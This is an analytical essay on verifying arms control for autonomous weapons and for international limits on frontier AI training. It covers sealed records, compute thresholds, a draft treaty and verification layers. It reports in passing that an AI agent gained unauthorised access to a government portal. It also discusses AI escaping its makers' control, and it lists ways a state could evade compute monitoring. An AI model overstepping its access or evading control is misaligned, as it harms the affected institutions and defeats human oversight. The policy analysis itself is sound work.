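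The seal also shows only that nobody has altered the record, not whether the operator thought about the decision. An army could have a soldier press a button whenever the software flags a target, much as officers reportedly approved targets flagged by Lavender in Gaza. Gubrud and Altmann foresaw this and would require commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, or else hold fire. A video of someone's hands would not show whether the commander had met this demanding standard.

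Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating the scheme. He also suggests a more modest use before any treaty exists, in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms that a recording is genuine. A state falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then defend itself with evidence. Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories show why this would be valuable.

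Gubrud and Altmann's treaty organisation would also investigate suspicious incidents. Investigators can learn a good deal about a landmine explosion from the mine itself, but for a drone attack they would need the drone's memory, which an explosion may destroy. If the drone came down intact, the accused state's enemy would probably have it, and the accused state could say the enemy had tampered with it.

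### Standards, declarations and national reviews

Other proposals leave the checking to the state that owns the weapon. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces them to two UN human rights experts. Philip Alston called for reliability tests and investigations in 2010, and his successor, Christof Heyns, asked governments in 2013 to be open about their legal reviews of robotic weapons.

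Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to agree on common tests for autonomous weapons. For instance, software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, so a standard could require trials in every kind of terrain where an army plans to use the software. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, without revealing sensitive details. Armies have a good reason to run such tests honestly, since unreliable drones could attack their own troops. But reliability tests do not limit what a weapon may do, and other governments would have to take the results on trust.

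National legal reviews have the same limits, and software updates add another. American policy calls for a new review after a substantial update to a weapon's AI model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial". A weapon that passed its review may be running a different model a few months later. Britain's 2024 guidance proposes certification and outside audits but is not binding.

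The chapter *Enforced Transparency* draws on the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that autonomous weapons based on deep learning resemble germs because both may be unpredictable and uncontrollable. It recommends safety and design standards for AI, confidence-building measures, and a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The convention is a discouraging model for the last two because its declarations are unchecked and often missing. A ban on "offensive" weapons would also depend on purpose, as the convention's ban does, and the same drone can be used to defend a trench or attack one.

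The Vienna Document, an agreement under which states in and around Europe exchange military information, offers a better model. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes measures based on it. The states already send each other photographs of their main weapons and observe each other's manoeuvres, and Altmann would extend the exchange to remotely controlled weapons. Observers could not see the software, but they could count the drones and the people operating them. If an army flew a thousand attack drones with only twenty operators, observers would have reason to suspect that the drones were autonomous.

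### Which rules outsiders could check

| Rule | What outsiders could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **No development** | Large field trials | Programming and simulation look like permitted work |
| **No possession** | Almost nothing, if remotely piloted drones are legal | The owner can install the software after an inspection |
| **Human control of every attack** | Nothing directly, though sealed records would help later | Unrecorded attacks and token approval |
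| **No autonomous attacks on people** | The victims, but not who or what chose them | The same weapon may legally attack vehicles |
| **Limits on behaviour** | The behaviour itself | An update can change it overnight |
| **No weapons of a certain physical type** | The weapon | Armies lose the remotely piloted version too |

The rules that are easiest to check would also require armies to give up the most. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because inspectors could check whether a vehicle had weapons but no seats. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann considered such a ban out of reach. Scharre and Lamberth suggested a narrower ban on all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Earlier treaties had likewise banned whole classes of missile, because inspectors could not easily have verified a ban on only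 the nuclear-armed ones. But small drones have since become essential in Ukraine, and a soldier can turn a civilian quadcopter into a weapon by attaching a grenade.

A ban on a physical type of weapon is more likely to succeed if the weapon is large and armies do not yet depend on it. One candidate might be aircraft built to release swarms of drones, such as China's Jetank, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list as demonstrated but not yet deployed. This ban would not cover most autonomous weapons, but other states could see whether anyone was breaking it.

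The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover more of what worries campaigners, but inspectors could not enforce it by examining hardware. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that whether a weapon is lethal depends on its use as well as its design. For example, a household hammer can kill, and high explosives may harm nobody if an army fires them only at empty equipment.

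Limits on how a weapon behaves can be checked without knowing whether a person or software is in control. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a rule for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships. Any nearby crew could see a violation, regardless of the software that caused it. Such rules suit peacetime, when the main danger is an accident that starts a fight.

### Would states cheat?

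Autonomous weapons clearly fail Iklé's main condition for accepting an unverified ban, which is that the weapon has little military value. They can work without a radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if cheap enough, be lost in large numbers, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. They can also react in a fraction of a second, while a remote operator needs seconds or even minutes.

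Opinion is divided on whether autonomous weapons meet another of his conditions, moral repugnance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed", but others argue that the weapons could spare civilians. Nobody defended anthrax that way. A ban could attract the wide membership he wanted, though probably not the United States or Russia.

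Cheating looks harder to deter in wartime than in peacetime. Suppose a government values winning a war at 100, and switching its drones to autonomous attack would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, for a gain G of 10. If inspectors have an even chance of proving the violation (p = 0.5), the loss L from being caught must be above 20 to deter it, a fifth of the value of victory. Sealed records might well give inspectors that chance, but the proof could come a year after the violation, when the violator may have won the war and other governments may want to trade with it again.

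An honest state's risk depends on how quickly it could respond. If it has similar drones and has prepared the software, it can switch them to autonomous operation within days of discovering that its enemy has done so. This lowers H, the harm of being cheated, and gives both sides a reason to hold back. But the rule then restrains only the use of autonomy, because every careful army will keep the software ready.

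It therefore matters a great deal whether software would work if an army had never used it in combat. Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which would be hard to hide. That argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now. The treaty they proposed would allow drones that find, track and rank targets by themselves but wait for a person's approval. An army that uses such drones every day is openly and legally testing nearly everything an autonomous version needs. Large swarms that coordinate their own attacks would probably still require trials that satellites could spot.

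### Is an unchecked rule still worth having?

Supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons can point to several bans that states respect without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth found that whether an agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success, and that armies hold back in war mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. On this view, a rule is useful even without inspections because each side learns from it what the other expects.

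A rule would also affect what armies do before a war. Officers train their troops and order equipment according to what the law allows, and companies design weapons they expect to sell. Preparing an army to fight with autonomous drones involves many people, any of whom might reveal a violation, as Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gubrud and Altmann would also require soldiers and citizens to report violations.

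The objection is that people can speak much more freely in some countries than in others. A democracy that secretly prepared autonomous weapons would risk exposure by its own engineers, journalists and courts, while a dictatorship could imprison anyone who revealed such work, so the ban would bind only honest governments. Altmann insists on verification because of this danger. He argues that even governments that meant to comply would be tempted to keep banned weapons in secret if they feared that others were doing so. The precedents are also weaker than they look, because no army needed bullets with invisible fragments to win a war.

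Better technology may not remove the objection. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Arms control and EDT*, a teaching text on emerging technologies, doubts that new tools can compensate for a lack of trust between states. Governments also sometimes use verification as an excuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, partly because of doubts about whether compliance could be verified. The government then commissioned the National Academies to study the technical problems. The Academies published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

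How much an honest government would lose depends on the rule. Under a requirement for human control, it could keep its drones, its operators and most of its software, so it would be far less exposed than a country that had destroyed its only stock of a weapon. But it would still be at a real disadvantage in the first days of a war against an enemy that had trained for autonomous attacks. For Estonia or Taiwan, those days might decide the war, so their governments would have good reason to refuse the rule. Countries with no powerful enemy nearby would risk little, and a common rule might keep their police and armies from buying machines that hunt people, but campaigners worry most about an arms race among other countries.

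## Agreements to limit advanced AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model a company or government may build. The United States and China have exchanged brief promises to discuss the risks. Researchers have drafted detailed agreements to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but neither government has adopted them. These drafts go much further than anything under discussion in Geneva, because they would restrict a technology that whole economies use and would send inspectors to check compliance.

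### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon. The two governments did not offer each other a way to check that the promise was being kept.

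Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). But Briefs.co reported that they signed no text on AI, set up no working group and published no timetable.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the September meeting in Washington, including a new dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same sentences but wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House,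 both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

The incident channel could still be useful. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could calm them. The channel is only a confidence-building measure, so they would have to decide for themselves whether to believe the explanation.

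At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

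Bessent told CNBC that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This is a loose limit, since a drone that picks out and destroys one tank is presumably not a major military action. That same day, American diplomats in Geneva were holding out for a non-binding text on autonomous weapons.

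### Calls from inside the companies

The pressure for stronger measures has come largely from people who build the technology. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

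Amodei argued that regulation would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. He opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Both governments were hostile at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both softened their language before the September meeting, but Trump again rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

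These insiders know more about their subject than most of the scientists of 1969 knew about germ weapons, and they have better access to governments. They also have a conflict of interest that Meselson did not. The executives run companies that earn money from AI, and rules that burden newcomers could protect those companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies much less to Coxon, who gave up his job, or to employees whose shares might lose value if development slowed.

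Far more money is also at stake with AI. By May 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for the year, according to The Next Web. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he closed some laboratories and one production plant, and hardly any agency still wanted to keep the arsenal.

The most important difference is that Nixon could act alone. He had nuclear weapons to fall back on, so he did not need to know what the Soviet Union was doing. A government that slowed its own AI companies would have no such substitute if a rival pulled ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. To succeed, advocates of slower AI development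 mostly have to solve the problem of verification, which advocates of germ disarmament did not have to do in 1969.

### Why the proposals count computation

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Training takes an enormous number of simple calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it.

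An agreement could in principle limit data, algorithms or finished models instead of compute, but these are information that anyone can copy onto a disk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny it to others, because only a few companies make advanced chips. And it comes in units that an inspector can count.

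The supply of chips matters most. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and a handful of factories use them to make nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could follow these chips from the factory, much as UN inspectors exposed Iraq's germ programme with the help of foreign companies' sales records for growth media. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres, partly because a cheat could spread one training run over many small sites.

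The European Union's AI Act already uses compute as a measure, placing extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari found that European and American rules have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent way to check them. American export controls restrict sales of chips to China, but they do not by themselves show how a buyer uses a chip or whether it stays where the buyer said it would.

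### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks building superintelligence (AI much better than humans at all mental tasks) with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop the advance of AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

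The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Permitted with approval and monitoring |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs well below the scale companies already reach. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

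Governments would first have to find the chips, using mandatory reports from owners, sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody would then be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities and would check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones.

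The draft also restricts research into more capable AI and into methods that would help people evade the monitoring. It provides for sanctions and visa bans against violators and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects. Iklé would have approved of this attention to what happens after a violation is detected. The threat is believable against a small country, but an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one, could start a war between nuclear powers.

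Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful technology, surrendering the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian control. Surrendering the lead may be the hardest part to negotiate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, recalls that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A common limit on AI training would be fairer to the country that is behind, which gives the leader less reason to accept it.

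### What a power meter would show

Electricity use makes it possible to compare a large data centre with the smallest clusters the draft is concerned with. An H100 draws about 700 watts. With its share of the servers, network and cooling, the total is roughly 1.4 kilowatts. For 100,000 chips that comes to

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW,

which is as much as more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A site like this needs its own high-voltage connection and large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. The 16 chips that the draft lets anyone own need about 22 kilowatts, as much as three home chargers for electric cars. No satellite or power company would notice them.

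Chips rarely spend all their time on useful work. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum, clusters of different sizes would reach the threshold for the draft's ban as follows.

| Cluster | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **16 chips** | 22 kW | 5 years |
| **320 chips** | 450 kW | 3 months |
| **100,000 chips** | 140 MW | 7 hours |

A cheat who wanted to break the ban within three months would therefore need only about 320 chips, worth some $10 million at 2025 prices. They would fit in one room and use less power than many factories. The cheat could also divide them among 20 clusters of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring, and connect them over the internet. This would slow training, but Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to watch quite small sites as distributed training improves.

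Everyone would know where the large data centre was, but by these figures its owner could break the ban in less than a day. An annual visit would be useless, so the draft requires inspectors to be there all the time.

Satellites and power records are much better at catching large violations than small ones. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take 32,000 chips three months and draw 45 megawatts. The draft's low limit provides a margin of safety but makes the smallest violations nearly undetectable. A higher limit would be easier to check but would leave less time to react if it turned out to be too high. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, which will make every violation somewhat easier to hide.

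### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification. Each layer would be a largely separate source of evidence, so one might still detect cheating that another missed.

| Layer | What it would detect | How ready it is | How a cheat could evade it |
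|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | Programs that differ from those the owner declared | Simple versions are common, but secure ones need research | Tamper with the chips or use older ones |
| **Taps on the network between chips** | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | Disguise the traffic |
| **Sensors for power and similar signals** | More computation than the owner declared | Needs research and secure places to analyse the data | Declare fake work that passes the tests |
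| **Whistleblower programmes** | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Use a small, loyal team |
| **Interviews with staff** | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon | Choose and coach good liars |
| **National intelligence** | Secret sites, smuggled chips, hidden orders | Already exists | Keep the project off networks and out of sight |

The chip features would reveal the most. An H100 already counts the operations it performs, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify the counts. Ansari describes proposals for a separate guard processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, that would record everything going in and out. He cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread.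 An agreement signed now could not rely on them until some time between 2032 and 2034.

Sensors outside the chips could come sooner, because technicians can add them to existing data centres. Inspectors would use them for an audit-like process that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The owner would list everything the chips did. Inspectors would repeat a few of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check that the descriptions are accurate, and then compare the total computation listed with an estimate based on the power readings.

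Even a small error in the inspectors' estimate could let an owner exceed the draft treaty's limit undetected. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the estimate could be wrong by 2%, the owner could hide 1.44 million chip-hours a month, enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is twice the limit. At that rate, it would take about four years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

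Simple detection methods have done well under cooperative conditions. In one test that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training from power, network and chip measurements with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner trying to fool it, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would lead to false accusations. Of the 20 mechanisms he examined, the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

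Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace some of this technology. In one quite crude scheme they suggest, inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but only a slow one to the outside. A slow connection can carry text to and from users, but not the huge volume of data that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Such groups would seriously hinder frontier training, though 128 H100s working without interruption could still pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months.

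### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could report violations that no device would catch, such as an undeclared data centre or a forbidden line of research. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and many AI researchers have shown they are willing to criticise their employers in public. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential programmes through which staff could report violations to inspectors without publishing trade secrets.

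Open criticism comes mostly from countries that tolerate it. Biopreparat employed thousands of people, yet Pasechnik did not defect until the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years. A Chinese engineer or an American with a security clearance who reported a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence. Treaty rules that protected whistleblowers abroad and gave their families asylum might help somewhat.

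AI may also reduce the number of people who know enough to report a secret project, which would make exposure less likely. If each member of a team independently has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 87% for a team of 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) but only 18% for a team of 20. Companies are handing more of their research to AI agents, and a government that did the same could run a secret project with fewer people than the Soviet Union needed to staff a single institute.

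### Would inspectors see too much?

Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that rivals may refuse inspections even if both want the agreement. An inspector in a data centre could learn how a company trains its models or steal the weights, which might be the most valuable thing in the building. The chips may also hold customers' private data or run military programs. An inspector could also learn how the data centre gets its power and cooling, and therefore how to disable it. Hatz notes that some strategists have proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening this kind of sabotage.

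Engineers are trying to design inspections that reveal only what an inspector needs to know, as the negotiators of the INF Treaty did with their missile sensor. A small, guarded computer cluster, trusted by both sides, could rerun part of a declared computing job and report only whether the results matched, without releasing any secret code.

The dispute would then be about who built the equipment. China would worry that American-designed chips contained a backdoor, and the United States would worry about any Chinese device attached to its most valuable computers. Each side would want to examine the hardware thoroughly, which is slow and may expose secrets. Hatz describes a similar finding about nuclear safety, that countries could share complex technology only if they already trusted each other quite a lot.

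Ansari thinks it is enough for inspectors' equipment to show traces of any break-in, even if it can't prevent one. International nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals. This is sensible for detecting violations, but less reassuring to a company worried about theft of its model weights, because discovering a break-in doesn't recover them.

The secrecy objection is strongest against the most intrusive checks, so an agreement could begin with less intrusive ones. Counting chips and watching the doors of a data centre would reveal little about the models inside. These checks would show whether a country was moving chips to a secret site, but not how it used the chips it had declared.

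### Better algorithms

A limit on computation gets weaker over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after five years it would be 1/32 of what it was. A model trained at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be as capable as one that took 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could do work that once required 512.

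Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and a rule that covers only training would miss some of this. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover these methods too.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every few years, but that would bring more ordinary users under inspection, including universities and small firms, and eventually the inspectors would have too many sites to watch. The draft treaty also restricts research. This fits its aim, since a cap on chips does not hold for decades if algorithms keep improving, but the restriction is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because new algorithms can come from a few people with a whiteboard and some small experiments. Britain's 1969 draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research aimed at making weapons, but the negotiators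 removed that ban.

Verification may also become harder as chipmaking spreads. Ansari argues that monitoring is possible now because there are few manufacturers, but that the time left for this is shrinking and may last no longer than it would take to develop the chip features. American export controls probably help verification by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, but hinder it by giving China a strong reason to build factories that no foreign inspector knows about.

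### How an agreement would end

A ban on germ weapons can last forever, because nobody expects a good use for them. Most advocates of limits on AI want to lift them once the technology is safe, so they have to specify who decides that it is safe, and how. Finke examined this question for an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps the computation used in training. None of the eight existing agreements he reviewed, including the Biological Weapons Convention, states what must be achieved before the whole agreement ends. They mostly describe how a single dissatisfied member may withdraw.

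Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit:

- **A fixed date** is simple to verify, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race as soon as the limit expires.
- **A period without serious accidents** is weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.
- **A panel of experts** could judge whether safety research has advanced enough, but governments may disagree with the panel about which dangers matter.
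- **A single international AI project** would end the race between companies, though no government is likely to hand it so much power.

He recommends postponing the hardest question, which is when the limits could be relaxed. The limits would take effect at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give time to gather better evidence, but a government could escape the limits by rejecting every proposal until the agreement expired.

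Finke would also let a member leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, for example if a country outside the agreement was catching up. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. That reasoning makes sense for a member that fears an outsider, but the departing member may itself be a danger to the others. If it already has 100,000 chips for running permitted models, it does not have to build a data centre. It could spend the four months preparing its data and code and, in the example above, pass the limit seven hours after its notice expired.

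Inspectors should therefore stay until the last day of the notice period, and the other members should be free to start preparing as soon as one member gives notice. A longer period would help them more, but it might also persuade a nervous government to leave early, as the six-month rule did with Finland and the Baltic states in the landmine treaty. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, and he points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which had no such clause. Yet Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits on battleships ended in 1936.

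### How far the bioweapons case applies

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that critics often reject the comparison because AI has many civilian uses and is hard to detect. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where a policy would not transfer, because it is worth knowing why. The comparison with germ weapons is useful for the same reason, and it makes verifying limits on AI look harder in some ways and easier in others.

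Cheating on an agreement to limit advanced AI looks harder to deter because the cheater could gain so much more. Soviet germ weapons had no clear military purpose and mostly could not reach the United States. A country that secretly built much more capable AI might gain an advantage in every weapon, every industry and intelligence work at once. The chance of detection would therefore have to be higher, and even certain detection will not deter cheating if the gain exceeds the penalty. A government might well think that a decisive lead in AI would protect it from any penalty its rivals could impose.

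Governments that complied with an unverified ban on advanced AI would also have more to lose than they did in 1972. Iklé could recommend the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate because he thought germ weapons were nearly useless. No American or Chinese leader would say that about frontier AI, so the main reason for accepting a ban without verification doesn't apply.

If superintelligence would escape its makers' control, a government that built it in secret would endanger itself, and so would gain less from cheating than it might seem. The Soviet anthrax program exposed residents of Sverdlovsk to a comparable risk, but not the Soviet leadership. Two governments that both expected to lose control of superintelligence would need little verification. But Trump and Xi have given no sign that they expect this, and each side could suspect that the other was less worried or more confident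 in its engineers.

Advanced AI is easier to check than biological weapons because it leaves more physical evidence. A fermenter for anthrax looks like a fermenter for livestock vaccine, needs little power and can come from many suppliers. A large AI project needs tens of thousands of chips from a few factories, and a lot of power to run them. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre, which leaves plenty of time to find it by satellite. I expect intelligence agencies would find most secret projects of that size before anyone switched them on, which they never managed with Soviet germ plants.

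Once a building has been found, inspectors still have to establish what it is used for. American newspapers had named Sverdlovsk as a suspected germ warfare site before the accident, and UN inspectors walked through Al Hakam without recognising its purpose. A data centre that answers customers' questions looks the same from outside as one that is training a forbidden model, and it can switch from one to the other within hours. Governments could use satellites to enforce a ban on large data centres, but a ban on certain uses of them would require inspectors to have the kind of access that neither superpower would grant to its biological laboratories in 1971.

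A ban on possessing a certain AI model would be about as hard to verify as the ban on keeping anthrax, because a trained model's weights fit on a few disks and anyone who has them can make more copies. But using a hidden model to do the work of thousands of people takes many chips, while growing an arsenal from a hidden vial of anthrax takes only nutrients and a tank. Inspectors who missed the model's training would therefore have another chance to detect the violation when the model was put to use.
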